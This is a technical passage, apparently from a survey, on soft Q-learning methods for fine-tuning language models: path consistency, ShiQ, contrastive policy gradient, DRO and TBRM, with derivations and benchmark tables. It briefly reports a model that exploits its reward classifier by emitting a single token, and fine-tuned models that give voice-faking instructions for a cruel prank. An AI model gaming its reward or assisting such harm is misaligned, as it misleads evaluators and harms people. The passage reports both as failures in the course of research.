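$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[R(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) - \alpha \log \pi(y \mid x)\right] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[R(x,y)] - \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

which is the KL-penalised objective with $\beta = \alpha$. A KL penalty is therefore an entropy bonus plus a reward for tokens that the reference policy considers likely. Guo and colleagues used the plain entropy bonus, but in some tasks their reward included the text's log-likelihood under GPT-2, which similarly favours ordinary language.

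We can now solve the two-token example exactly by working backwards from the end. With $\beta = 0.5$ and the reference policy's probabilities of 0.9 for a and 0.1 for b, each a adds $0.5 \log 0.9 = -0.053$ to the total and each b adds $0.5 \log 0.1 = -1.151$. A second b also earns the reward of 1.

| Prefix | Q-value of a | Q-value of b | Value of the prefix | Optimal probability of b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
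| "b" | −0.053 | 1 − 1.151 = −0.151 | 0.247 | 0.451 |
| "a" | −0.053 | −1.151 | 0 | 0.100 |
| Start | −0.053 + 0 = −0.053 | −1.151 + 0.247 = −0.904 | 0.031 | 0.154 |

The probability of "bb" is 0.154 × 0.451, or 6.9%, which matches the earlier calculation over whole outputs. The value at the start, 0.031, is also the maximum of the objective, $\beta \log Z(x)$. So the values are the logarithms, scaled by $\beta$, of the sums that made the whole-output formula impractical, one for each prefix.

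The value of "b" is higher than the 0.1 it had under the reference policy, because the optimal policy picks a second b more often. It is still far below the 1 of ordinary Q-learning, because the KL penalty discourages always picking b.

### Path consistency

Soft Q-learning could use the same kind of loss as ordinary Q-learning, with the log-sum-exp in place of the maximum. Guo and colleagues rejected this version because it would still bootstrap at every step and update one token's value at a time. Instead, they adapted a method by Nachum and colleagues that uses a different form of the same equations. Taking the logarithm of the policy equation and replacing $Q(s,a)$ with $r(s,a) + V(s')$ gives

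$$V(s_t) - V(s_{t+1}) = r_t - \alpha \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)$$

The optimal policy and values satisfy this for every token at every prefix, including bad tokens. Conversely, any policy and values that satisfy the equation everywhere must be optimal. Rearranging the equation gives $\pi(a \mid s)\,e^{V(s)/\alpha} = e^{(r(s,a) + V(s'))/\alpha}$. Summing both sides over all tokens gives the log-sum-exp equation for $V(s)$, because the probabilities sum to one. For texts of limited length, that equation determines the values one prefix at a time, starting from the end, so it has only one solution.

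Now add up the equation for every token from position $t$ to the end. The intermediate values cancel, and the value after the end of the text is zero:

$$V(s_t) = R(x,y) - \alpha \sum_{l=t}^{T} \log \pi(y_l \mid x, y_{<l})$$

With a KL penalty, $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ replaces $\log \pi$. In the two-token example, the optimal policy gives "bb" a probability of 0.0694, so this formula gives the start a value of 1 − 0.5 log(0.0694/0.01) ≈ 0.031. For "ba", which has zero reward and an optimal probability of 0.0846, it gives −0.5 log(0.0846/0.09), which is also about 0.031. The values match because a bad output is less probable under the optimal policy than under the reference policy, by exactly enough to make up for its missing reward.

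Ordinary Q-learning has no sound equivalent of this multi-step target. If a training text contains a token that isn't the best choice, the final reward no longer shows what the best continuation would have earned. For "ba", a multi-step target for the initial b would be 0, although the correct value of b in ordinary Q-learning is 1. In soft Q-learning, the log-probability term accounts for the poor choice of second token.

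Guo and colleagues turned both equations into squared losses:

$$L_{\text{one}} = \frac{1}{2}\left(r_t + \bar{V}(s_{t+1}) - \bar{V}(s_t) - \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right)^2$$

$$L_{\text{multi}} = \frac{1}{2}\left(R(x,y) - \bar{V}(s_t) - \sum_{l=t}^{T} \log \pi(y_l \mid x, y_{<l})\right)^2$$

The values come from a slowly updated copy of the model, and training minimises the two losses together. The gradient passes through the log-probabilities, which depend on the logits of the whole vocabulary, so every token's logit changes at each position. Maximum likelihood training always raises the observed token's probability, whereas these losses move it towards a target and lower it if it is too high.

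The multi-step loss applies the reward directly to early tokens. Suppose the two-token example uses a KL penalty, training starts from the reference policy with all values at zero, and the training text is "bb". The one-step error is 1 for the second b and 0 for the first, so the first update changes only the second. The multi-step error is 1 at both positions, so the first update makes both tokens more probable.

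These losses can train on text from any source because the equations hold for every text when the policy is optimal. If a text violates them, the policy or the values are wrong. A policy gradient would need importance ratios for text that the current policy didn't generate. Nachum and colleagues note that the squared error becomes biased when the next state is partly random. This doesn't affect a single response, but it could matter in a conversation, where the user writes part of the next prefix.

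Soft Q-learning can train on any text, but it may not learn the right policy if the data covers too little. If the training data contains only "bb", a model can satisfy the consistency equations by keeping the reference policy and setting the values of both prefixes to 1. The mistake shows up only when the data also includes an output such as "ba", whose reward is 0. The proof that consistency implies optimality requires the equation to hold for all tokens at all prefixes, and no dataset comes close to covering them. Guo and colleagues therefore mixed existing texts with fresh samples from the model.

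### Forerunners

Several earlier methods had used parts of this approach. *Reward Augmented Maximum Likelihood for Neural Structured Prediction* (Norouzi, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) introduced RAML, which trains by maximum likelihood on altered copies of each reference text. It draws each copy with probability proportional to $e^{R/\alpha}$, where the reward $R$ is minus the number of edits. This distribution is the optimal policy for the reward with an entropy bonus. But RAML minimises the KL divergence from that policy to the model, whereas reinforcement learning minimises the divergence from the model to that policy.

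In speech recognition, RAML cut the error rate for individual sounds from 22.2% to 19.9% while training almost entirely on altered references. In English–French translation, it raised average BLEU from 36.5 to 36.9. RAML is stable and can train a randomly initialized model because it samples from a fixed distribution. But it needs a reward for which high-scoring outputs are easy to construct, as they are when the reward is the number of edits to a reference but not when it is a classifier's score.

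*Sequence Tutor* (Jaques, Gu and colleagues, 2016) was an early paper to use Q-learning with a KL penalty for diverging from a pretrained sequence model, which it applied to generating melodies and molecules. For the melodies, the researchers trained a network on 30,000 songs and then rewarded it for following rules of composition. The share of notes in overlong repetitions fell from 63% to almost zero, and listeners preferred the new melodies.

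Jaques and colleagues also tested ordinary Q-learning with $\log \pi_{\text{ref}}$ in the reward but no entropy bonus and, after training, sampled from a softmax of its Q-values. Listeners rated its melodies about as highly as those of the best soft version, so the experiment gives little evidence that the entropy bonus itself helped. The experiment also avoided the problem of late rewards. Many of the rules applied to individual notes, and future rewards were discounted by half at each step, so a reward ten notes away counted for about a thousandth of its value.

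In translation, Dai, Xie and Hovy (2018), in *From Credit Assignment to Entropy Regularization*, proved that breaking RAML's target distribution down into next-token probabilities leads to the soft Bellman equations. They used this in two ways. One method learns soft Q-values and trains the translation model to match the resulting token probabilities. The other adds an entropy bonus to the actor-critic method of Bahdanau and colleagues. The table gives average BLEU over nine runs on the German–English talks that MIXER had used:

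| Training | BLEU |
|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 27.01 |
| RAML | 27.74 |
| RAML with soft Q-values for each token | 28.16 |
| Actor-critic | 28.04 |
| Actor-critic with an entropy bonus | 28.30 |

The gain from the bonus nearly disappeared (28.06) when Dai and colleagues rewarded only the current step's entropy and left future entropy out of the critic's values. This supports the soft definition of value, which includes all later bonuses. Stability was still a problem. Without a slow copy of the critic, validation BLEU fell below that of maximum likelihood training, and too large a bonus made training diverge. Both methods need good reference translations because the network that estimates Q-values takes them as input.

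*Text Generation by Learning from Demonstrations* (Pang and He, 2020) introduces GOLD, which also learns off-policy but uses a policy gradient instead of Q-learning. It trains on the reference texts alone, with no samples from the model. GOLD weights each reference token's gradient by the model's current probability for that token, so training concentrates on tokens to which the model already gives high probability. The reward is high when a model trained by maximum likelihood assigns high probability to the token and the next few tokens.

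On a task of writing questions about a passage, GOLD raised BLEU from 14.23 to 16.10, while policy gradients on BLEU itself reached only 14.55. In a comparison that used a stronger pretrained model, human raters preferred GOLD's questions 38% of the time and those of maximum likelihood training 28.5% of the time. However, GOLD reduced coverage of the reference questions. Perplexity on them rose from 29 to 158 because the model assigned low probability to the harder ones.

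Pang and He also found that the quality of GOLD's questions held steady as they got longer, while questions from a model trained with maximum likelihood got worse beyond 14 words. They attribute this to training on the model's own distribution of prefixes. However, their simplified weights correct only for the choice of the next token, and the prefixes still come from the references. More likely, quality holds steady because GOLD's model concentrates on safe tokens and so makes fewer mistakes in the first place.

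### Experiments with noisy or missing references

Guo and colleagues chose a task with deliberately poor training data. Given a sentence such as "two men on bicycles competing in a race", the model had to write another sentence that follows from it. They selected 50,000 sentence pairs to which a classifier assigned, on average, a 50% probability that the second sentence followed from the first. More than two-fifths of the pairs scored below 20%. The reward was the sum of the classifier's score, the log-likelihood under GPT-2, and the BLEU overlap with the given sentence.

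The table shows test results with beam search. Lower perplexity means more fluent text, and higher entropy means more varied words.

| Training | Judged to follow | Perplexity | Entropy of words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 80.2% | 5.5 | 5.42 |
| GOLD | 79.9% | 5.5 | 5.49 |
| Maximum likelihood, then policy gradients | 94.1% | 6.3 | 5.20 |
| Soft Q-learning, one-step loss only | 94.8% | 214 | 0 |
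| Soft Q-learning, both losses | 96.2% | 8.4 | 5.58 |

GOLD did no better than maximum likelihood training, which makes sense because it treats its training texts as good examples. Full soft Q-learning had the highest success rate and the most varied words, although its sentences were less fluent than those from policy gradients. Guo and colleagues also compared the methods at different levels of sampling randomness, with baselines that included MIXER and self-critical training. Soft Q-learning had the best balance of accuracy and diversity.

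The model trained with the one-step loss wrote the same single token every time, which shows how much the multi-step loss contributed. But the classifier used for scoring, which had also supplied the reward, labelled this token as following from the given sentence 94.8% of the time. A high score on this measure therefore isn't good evidence of a useful sentence. The full method's outputs include "a young woman is present" and "a man is on the beach", which are correct but leave out most of the original sentence.

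In a separate test of a classifier's robustness, soft Q-learning produced more varied misclassified sentences than policy gradients, which kept repeating a few.

A third task had no suitable training texts at all. The model had to write a short prompt that would steer a small version of GPT-2 towards one of seven topics, such as science or religion. To score a prompt, GPT-2 continued a given opening sentence after it, and the reward combined a classifier's topic score with the fluency of the continuation. No gradient can pass through this pipeline, but a reward can come out of it. For existing texts, Guo and colleagues used noisy strings made from topic keywords and automatic paraphrases. The table gives average topic scores out of 100:

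| Training | Up to 5 tokens | Up to 10 tokens | Up to 15 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood on the noisy texts | 32.7 | – | – |
| Soft Q-learning on the noisy texts only | 44.5 | – | – |
| Soft Q-learning with its own samples too | 60.8 | 70.6 | 74.6 |
| Maximum likelihood, then policy gradients | 64.3 | 65.4 | 71.7 |

In the first three rows, using the reward on the same noisy texts added about 12 points, and adding the model's own samples added another 16. So off-policy learning helped here, but it wasn't a substitute for exploration.

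The comparison with policy gradients is less clear. Policy gradients did better with the shortest prompts, and soft Q-learning did better on six of the seven topics at 10 tokens. At 15 tokens, soft Q-learning's lead came entirely from the computers topic, where it scored 70 against 47. Policy gradients were slightly ahead on average across the other six. The prompts didn't have to be readable, and one that soft Q-learning found for computers was "macintoshintoshintoshintoshintosh".

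Both methods beat two existing techniques that steer GPT-2 during generation. PPLM scored 20.7 and GeDi 46.0, although GeDi had trouble with two topic names that its tokeniser split into pieces. Generating a sentence took 0.07 seconds with a learned prompt, compared with 5.58 for PPLM and 1.05 for GeDi.

Finally, Guo and colleagues trained models from scratch on E2E, a dataset of restaurant descriptions with clean references, using BLEU as the reward:

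| Training | Test BLEU |
|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 41.75 |
| Policy gradients from scratch | 0.00 |
| Maximum likelihood, then policy gradients | 42.26 |
| Soft Q-learning from scratch | 41.70 |

Soft Q-learning succeeded where policy gradients alone learned nothing, but the comparison isn't quite fair because soft Q-learning also trained on the reference texts as off-policy examples, while the policy gradient model trained only on its own incoherent output. With clean references available, soft Q-learning had no advantage over maximum likelihood training, which is simpler. It was, however, much less sensitive than policy gradients to the scale of the reward. When Guo and colleagues multiplied the reward by factors of up to 1,000, policy gradients tended to collapse at badly chosen scales.

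All of these experiments used small models. By default, the generator was a transformer with three layers and 64 hidden dimensions. The scores came from automatic metrics, often the same ones used in the reward.

### Starting from a pretrained model

Training from scratch was a strength in 2021, but today's language models get most of their abilities from pretraining. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning a model trained by maximum likelihood was harder with their losses in preliminary experiments. They suspected that the two objectives conflicted, because soft Q-learning treats the logits as Q-values.

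Clavier and colleagues trace the problem to the overall level of the logits. Logits of 2 and 0 give the same probabilities as logits of 12 and 10, so maximum likelihood training does not favor either pair. But if the logits are treated as Q-values, the prefix has a value of 2.1 under the first pair and 12.1 under the second. Suppose two successive prefixes have these values, the reward is zero, and there is a KL penalty towards the pretrained model. The pretrained model is then already the optimal policy, but the one-step loss still measures an error of 10 for the token between the two prefixes.

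The losses that Guo and colleagues used can't correct this directly, because their gradient passes only through the log-probabilities, which don't change when all the logits at a prefix rise or fall by the same amount. Training instead responds to the error by changing the token's probability, which was already correct. ShiQ avoids this by measuring the logits and values relative to those of the pretrained model.

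## ShiQ: fitting soft Q-learning to pretrained models

Clavier and colleagues designed ShiQ, short for "Shifted-Q", as a soft Q-learning loss for pretrained models. One of its main aims is to prevent the arbitrary level of the logits from causing updates to a policy that is already optimal. The reference policy, for example, is optimal when every reward is zero.

### A needless update

Write $\ell(s,a)$ for the logit of token $a$ at prefix $s$, and $v(s) = \log \sum_a e^{\ell(s,a)}$ for the log-sum-exp of the logits there. Suppose that $v$ is 10 at one prefix and 12 at the next, and that $\beta = 0.1$. With zero reward, the one-step loss for the token between them is

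$$\left(\beta v_{\text{ref}}(s_{t+1}) - \beta v_{\text{ref}}(s_t)\right)^2 = (1.2 - 1.0)^2 = 0.04$$

The loss isn't zero, so training changes a policy that was already optimal. The gradient raises the logit of the token in the text and doesn't change the other logits at that prefix, so the token becomes more probable whether or not it was a good choice. At the next prefix, the gradient lowers the logits of more probable tokens by a larger amount, which flattens the distribution.

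The problem is worse at the end of the text. The value after the last token is zero by definition, so if $v$ is 12 just before that token, the error is 1.2 and the loss is 1.44. If the reward for a correct answer is 1, this error from the arbitrary level of $v$ is larger than the reward.

B-coder, an earlier Q-learning method for writing programs, had the same problem. It added a separate value network and pretrained that network to fit the Bellman equation, whereas ShiQ changes the equation itself.

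### Three changes to the Bellman equation

The first change lets the trained model generate text without the reference model. In one standard form of soft Q-learning with a KL penalty, the optimal policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\, e^{Q(s,a)/\beta}$. If the network's logits were these Q-values, generating each token would require running both models. ShiQ instead trains the logits to equal $\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s) + Q(s,a)/\beta$, up to a constant that depends only on the prefix. An ordinary softmax then gives the policy, and the usual sampling settings work as before.

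The second change is reward shaping, which adds an artificial reward at each token without changing the optimal policy. ShiQ adds $\beta v_{\text{ref}}(s_t) - \beta v_{\text{ref}}(s_{t+1})$. For the transition from 10 to 12, this is −0.2, which exactly cancels the error. Over a whole response, everything cancels except $\beta v_{\text{ref}}(x)$, and since this is the same for every response to the prompt, it can't favour one over another. The Bellman equation becomes

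$$\beta\left(\ell(s,a) - \ell_{\text{ref}}(s,a)\right) = r(s,a) + \beta\left(v(s') - v_{\text{ref}}(s')\right)$$

The network now only has to learn how far each logit should move from its pretrained value. In the two-token example with $\beta = 0.5$, a second b after a first b has a reward of 1, so its logit should rise by 1/0.5 = 2. That raises $v$ at the prefix "b" by 0.49, so the logit of an initial b should also rise by 0.49. The other four logits should keep their pretrained values, whatever those are.

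Finally, ShiQ adds up the equation from each token to the end of the text, as in path consistency, so that the reward reaches early tokens immediately. For a single reward at the end, the loss for one response is

$$L = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(R(x,y) - \beta \sum_{l=t}^{T} \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x, y_{<l})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x, y_{<l})} - \beta\left(v(s_t) - v_{\text{ref}}(s_t)\right)\right)^2$$

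If there are intermediate rewards, the sum of the rewards from token $t$ onwards replaces $R$. The loss does not need the slowly updated copy of the model that Guo and colleagues used, so training keeps only two models in memory.

The shaping is exact only when the reward is zero. If every response earned a reward of 10, the reference policy would still be optimal, but every error would start at 10 and training would again change the model needlessly. Preference models have an arbitrary zero point, so it makes sense to centre their scores before using this loss.

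### What the uniqueness result requires

Clavier and colleagues prove that the loss has a unique minimum and that the softmax of the logits at that minimum is the optimal policy. The proof assumes that the training data include every output the reference model can produce, but each output can occur at any frequency and come from any model.

For text, no dataset can meet this condition, because the reference model's softmax gives some probability to every sequence of tokens up to the length limit. With less data, a loss of zero guarantees little, as in the earlier case where the data contained only "bb". What the model learns about outputs missing from the data then depends on how the network generalises, which the theorem doesn't cover.

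### Contrastive policy gradient and DRO

Two other methods also learn from stored responses with scores, without importance ratios. They treat a response as a single action and start from the fact that, under the optimal policy, $R(x,y) - \beta \log(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x))$ has the same value, $\beta \log Z(x)$, for every response to a prompt.

*Contrastive Policy Gradient* (Flet-Berliac, Grinsztajn and colleagues, 2024) avoids computing it by comparing two responses to the same prompt. The loss is the squared difference between the values of this expression for the two responses. If two summaries have rewards of 2 and 1 and $\beta = 0.1$, training raises the ratio of the better summary's probability to the other's by a factor of $e^{10}$. DPO would use only the fact that one summary is better.

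Pairs of responses are often unavailable because users who click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button usually rate one response at a time. *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment* (Richemond, Tang et al., 2024) therefore proposed Direct Reward Optimisation (DRO), which trains a separate network to estimate $\beta \log Z(x)$. DRO trains on responses from another source, so a poor estimate of this value biases the gradient as well as adding noise, whereas a poor baseline in REINFORCE adds only noise.

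| Method | Estimate of $\beta \log Z(x)$ | Scored responses per prompt | Extra network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive policy gradient | The same expression for another response | Two | No |
| DRO | The output of a value network | One | Yes |
| ShiQ | $\beta(v(x) - v_{\text{ref}}(x))$ | One | No |

ShiQ can get by with a sum over the vocabulary because, once trained, the logits already include the values of later prefixes.

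Richemond and colleagues had tried taking the value from the policy's own logits, but this worked much worse than using a separate value network. They used a language model to compare the responses of a 770-million-parameter model before and after training. The trained model won 55.5% of the comparisons when the value came from its own logits and 76.6% when it came from a separate network. The arbitrary level of the pretrained logits may explain the difference, although they didn't test this.

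### Two small tests

The simplest test has three possible outputs with rewards of 2.5, 2 and 1. The reference policy chooses each a third of the time, and $\beta$ is 0.5, so the optimal policy chooses them 70.5%, 26.0% and 3.5% of the time. The data come from two other policies, one that chooses the worst output 70% of the time and one that chooses it 90% of the time. ShiQ and contrastive policy gradient both found the optimal policy, but ShiQ was slightly faster.

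DPO converged to a different policy, but the test put it at a disadvantage because the output with the higher reward always won in the simulated preferences. DPO assumes the Bradley–Terry model, under which an output with a reward of 2.5 should beat one with a reward of 2 only 62% of the time.

The other test is a five-by-five grid in which a program must reach the far corner. In one version, reaching the corner earns a reward of 7. In the other, it earns 3, and a square on the way earns 4. The data mix paths from the optimal policy with random ones. ShiQ, DPO and contrastive policy gradient all learned to reach the corner when it held the whole reward, but only ShiQ consistently collected both parts when the reward was split.

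In the split version, ShiQ has more information than the other methods. It trains the moves before the valuable square towards a total of 7 and the moves after it towards 3, while the other methods use one result for the whole path. The test therefore shows that ShiQ can use intermediate rewards, but not that it learns better from the same information.

### Tests on language models

Clavier and colleagues then fine-tuned Command R7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from Cohere, where most of them worked. They used Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness datasets and UltraFeedback, a collection of instructions with scored responses. In these single-turn tests, each response received one reward.

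On the helpfulness and harmlessness data, a reward model scored the outputs for 128 new prompts. ShiQ and contrastive policy gradient reached similar rewards at a similar KL divergence from the reference policy, and DPO and DRO improved the reward less. On UltraFeedback, ShiQ again matched contrastive policy gradient, while DPO reached similar rewards only at a much higher KL divergence. ShiQ doesn't use information about which responses belong to the same prompt, so it can also train on data that contrastive policy gradient can't use.

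The comparison with DRO is weaker than it looks, because Clavier and colleagues tested a variant without the separate value network, which had made the most difference in the experiments by Richemond and colleagues. The comparison with contrastive policy gradient is probably fairer, since five members of the ShiQ team had also helped develop that method.

A reward model's score can also miss obvious faults. Clavier and colleagues show how models trained with all four methods respond to a user who wants to fake a voice for a cruel prank call. Every model goes on to write the user's side of the conversation too. After 600 training steps, the DRO model's response at first resists the request but ends up giving instructions for faking a voice. One prompt isn't enough to rank the methods, but these are serious failures for models trained on helpfulness and harmlessness. Clavier and colleagues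 acknowledge that ShiQ's only protection against flaws in a learned reward is the KL penalty.

ShiQ earned a higher total reward than contrastive policy gradient and a multi-turn version of DPO on BFCL-V3, a benchmark in which a model handles a series of requests by calling functions. A program checks whether the calls had the right effect, so each turn can have its own reward. As in the grid, ShiQ had the advantage of using information about which turns had earned the reward.

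The dataset had only 160 conversations for training and 40 for testing. If each test conversation was scored as pass or fail, a success rate near 50% would have a standard error of about 8 percentage points. The lead is plausible, given the similar result in the grid, but 40 conversations are too few to measure it precisely.

### Which changes matter

Clavier and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time:

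| Version | Single-turn tests | Function calling |
|---|---|---|
| Without the reference value $v_{\text{ref}}$ | Worse, with a higher loss early in training | Worse |
| Without the multi-step sum | The reward failed to spread to earlier tokens | Not tested |
| With one squared error per response or turn instead of one per token | About the same as ShiQ | About the same as ShiQ |

The version without $v_{\text{ref}}$ still found the optimal policy in the three-output test. This fits the theory, in which the arbitrary level of the logits affects how training proceeds but not the optimum. That version is close to the method of Guo and colleagues, with a KL penalty added and the slow copy removed. Its poor results suggest that the level of the logits was one reason their losses worked badly on pretrained models.

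The last row suggests that ShiQ's lead in function calling came from using the reward for each turn, not from computing a separate error for every token. With a single reward at the end, the version with one error per response has the same optimal policy and is simpler. The token-level loss could still help when individual tokens have their own rewards, but none of the language model experiments tested this.

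All the training was offline, on responses collected beforehand. ShiQ can also learn from fresh samples, which helped soft Q-learning a lot in Guo and colleagues' prompt-writing task. The experiments didn't compare ShiQ with PPO or GRPO, so they can't show whether it is better than the usual on-policy training.

No independent group appears to have replicated the results. In the closest later work, *Bellman-Consistent Trajectory RL for LLM Arithmetic Reasoning*, Li (2026) trained a model on Countdown puzzles with one squared error per response and no reference value. Li subtracted from each response's error the average error of other responses to the same prompt. These responses share the prompt's value, so its arbitrary level cancels, much as it does in contrastive policy gradient. This made the gradient less noisy, but it requires several responses per prompt, which ShiQ was designed to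 avoid.

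## TBRM against PPO and GRPO in mathematics

Yuan and colleagues compared Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization (TBRM), a value-based method, with PPO and GRPO on mathematics problems. The ShiQ experiments didn't include PPO or GRPO. TBRM resembles the version of ShiQ with one squared error per response, but it leaves out the reference value and learns from freshly generated solutions.

### One error for the whole response

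TBRM builds on Bellman residual minimisation, an idea from the 1980s. The Bellman residual is the difference between the two sides of the Bellman equation, and training minimises its square. This method has a weakness that *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) calls the double-sampling problem. Suppose an action leads with equal probability to a state worth 0 or a state worth 1. The correct Q-value is 0.5, but every observed residual is 0.5 or −0.5, so the squared error is 0.25 even when all the values are right. Training can reduce this error by wrongly making the two states' values more alike. Measuring the real error would take two independent samples of the next state. Text generation avoids the problem because its transitions are deterministic.

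TBRM treats the model's logits, multiplied by $\beta$, as soft Q-values. As before, $\ell(s,a)$ is a logit and $v(s)$ is the log-sum-exp of the logits at a prefix. The residual for one token is

$$\delta_t = \beta \ell(s_t,y_t) - \left[r_t + \beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t) + \beta v(s_{t+1})\right]$$

Since $\ell(s_t,y_t) = \log \pi(y_t \mid s_t) + v(s_t)$, this equals

$$\delta_t = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)} + \beta v(s_t) - \beta v(s_{t+1}) - r_t$$

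Ordinary Bellman residual minimisation squares each residual and adds up the squares. If the reward comes only at the end, it appears in just the last of these squares. TBRM adds up the residuals first and then squares the total. The intermediate values cancel, $v$ is zero after the last token, and the loss for one response becomes

$$L = \left(\beta v(x) + \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} - R(x,y)\right)^2$$

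In the two-token example with $\beta = 0.5$, the total for "bb" at the optimum is 0.031 + 0.5 log(0.0694/0.01) − 1 = 0.031 + 0.969 − 1 = 0, as it should be. The reward affects early tokens from the first update, as it does with the multi-step loss of Guo and colleagues.

This loss needs fewer parts than PPO or GRPO. TBRM computes the prompt's value from the logits, so it needs neither PPO's value network nor GRPO's group of responses. It has no importance ratios because the total is zero at the optimum for every response, whichever model generated it. It also has no clipping, because once a response is probable enough, the total changes sign and the gradient pushes the response's probability back down.

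The loss adds the residuals before squaring, so a positive residual can cancel a negative one. This is harmless if the errors cancel on every continuation. Suppose the residual for an initial b is 0.3. For "ba" and "bb" both to have a total of zero, the second token must have a residual of −0.3 in each. The Q-values of both second tokens are then too low by the same amount, which doesn't affect the softmax, so the policy is still optimal. Cancellation can cause problems when the data contain only some of the continuations.

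TBRM also differs from the losses of Guo and colleagues in that its gradient passes through the value $v(x)$, which they took from a slowly updated copy of the model. Yuan and colleagues illustrate the difference with two possible answers, one with a reward of 1 and the other with 0. The model can represent only two sets of Q-values, the correct ones and a pair of zeros. If it starts from the zeros with $\beta = 0.1$, and Q-values are in the units of the reward, a loss with a frozen value gives a squared error of 1 for keeping the zeros and about 1.73 for switching to the correct values, so the model never switches. With TBRM the model does switch, because the loss is zero at the correct values. A real network could move between the two gradually, so the example proves only that freezing the value can cause this failure.

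Omitting the reference value has little effect on the error at the $\beta = 0.002$ that Yuan and colleagues used, even though ShiQ was designed to correct the arbitrary level of the pretrained logits. If $v(x)$ starts at 12, it adds 0.024 to the error, compared with 1.2 at $\beta = 0.1$.

However, such a small $\beta$ puts the exact optimum far from the starting point. For a problem that the reference policy solves one time in five, $v(x)$ would have to rise to about 498. Until it has risen a good part of the way, a correct solution has an error near −1 and an incorrect one an error near 0, so almost all the learning comes from correct solutions, much as in REINFORCE without a baseline.

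### What the theorem guarantees

Yuan and colleagues prove that a model with a low enough TBRM loss has a nearly optimal policy, even if its training data came from another model. This is hard to prove because a low loss means small errors on the training responses, while the model's performance depends on the errors on responses that it and the optimal policy would write. Reweighting whole responses by their importance ratios relates these two sets of errors, but the ratios can grow exponentially with response length.

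For example, suppose a robot turns left or right 100 times, and its state records only how many turns it has made. The training data come from random turns, and the policy of interest always turns left. This policy is $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, times as likely as random turning to produce 100 left turns, but only twice as likely to turn left at any single step.

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), who also worked on TBRM, showed in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that the ratio at single steps is enough. Their argument relies on the fact that what happens after a state doesn't depend on how the robot got there. If the summed error before some state varied a lot from path to path, the errors after it couldn't cancel it on every path, and some paths in the data would have large totals. So if the totals are small, the summed error before a state must vary little between paths, at least for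 states that appear often in the data. They bound the increase in squared error by roughly the single-step ratio times the cube of the number of steps, or 2 million for the robot.

Yuan and colleagues found a simpler proof and a tighter bound. For a data policy $\mu$ and any other policy $\pi$,

$$\left(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_t \delta_t\right]\right)^2 \le \left(1 + \sum_t \chi^2_t\right) \mathbb{E}_{\mu}\left[\left(\sum_t \delta_t\right)^2\right]$$

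Here $\chi^2_t$ measures how much the two policies differ in the states they reach and the actions they take at step $t$. It is the average under $\pi$ of the probability ratio between them, minus 1. For the robot it is 1 at every step, so the factor is 101.

The proof splits the total error into its expected value at the start and a "surprise" at each step, the amount by which that step changes the expected total. Under the data policy, surprises at different steps are uncorrelated, so the average squared total is the sum of the average squares. Each surprise involves only one step, and the penalty for switching policies is only that step's $\chi^2_t$.

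Text differs from the robot example because different token sequences always produce different prefixes. The states therefore form a tree whose branches never rejoin, as *Free Everywhere, Exact on Trees* (2026) points out. At the last token, the state and the action together make up the entire response. If the robot's turns were tokens, the last $\chi^2_t$ alone would be $2^{100} - 1$, so the exponential growth would return. In their analysis of DPO, Jia and colleagues acknowledge that for token-level language models, single-step coverage "essentially reduces to trajectory-level concentrability", which is the whole-response ratio they wanted to avoid.

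Coverage can be good even when responses are long. Suppose the data come from the reference policy, which solves a problem one time in five. With a small $\beta$, the optimal policy makes each correct solution at most five times as probable, however long it is. But the theorem's coverage term is the worst case over every policy the network can represent, and many of those policies give high probability to responses that almost never appear in the data.

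The full bound on how far the trained policy falls short of the optimal one is, up to constants and logarithms,

$$\sqrt{T\, C \left(\varepsilon + \frac{T^2 d}{N}\right)}$$

where $T$ is the maximum length, $C$ the coverage term, $\varepsilon$ the distance of the loss from its minimum, $d$ the number of parameters and $N$ the number of responses. In the larger single-sample experiment, $T$ was 2,048, $d$ about 7 billion and $N$ about 97,000. The last term is then about $3 \times 10^{11}$, while the reward for a solution is at most 1. So the theorem says that enough data from a broad enough source would work, but it says nothing useful about the accuracy of this particular model.

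The theorem also assumes that the network can represent the optimal Q-values and that training gets close to the minimum. Jang's later paper, *Statistical Complexity of Soft Bellman Residual Minimization*, is relevant to the second assumption. It proves that with stochastic gradient descent, the statistical error in the soft Bellman residual objective shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ for $n$ samples.

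### Results on six benchmarks

Yuan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on about 17,400 problems with whole-number answers, the collection DAPO used. Each of the 760 training steps used 128 problems, and solutions could be up to 2,048 tokens long. They generated one solution per problem for PPO and four for GRPO, and tested TBRM with both one and four.

Scores on the two AIME sets and AMC23, another set of competition problems, are averages over 32 sampled answers per problem. The other three benchmarks use a single answer per problem, generated by choosing the most probable token at each step. All scores are percentages, and the last column is the mean of the other six.

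| Model and training | AIME24 | AIME25 | AMC23 | MATH-500 | Minerva Math | OlympiadBench | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1.5 billion, before training** | 5.0 | 1.9 | 24.9 | 63.4 | 16.5 | 30.8 | 23.8 |
| PPO, one sample | 11.4 | 4.5 | 46.6 | 72.2 | 26.8 | 36.0 | 32.9 |
| TBRM, one sample | 13.2 | 5.6 | 48.6 | 72.2 | 27.2 | 35.7 | 33.8 |
| GRPO, four samples | 13.0 | 7.1 | 49.9 | 71.2 | 28.7 | 37.5 | 34.6 |
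| TBRM, four samples | 14.3 | 6.9 | 52.0 | 72.2 | 30.5 | 36.1 | 35.3 |
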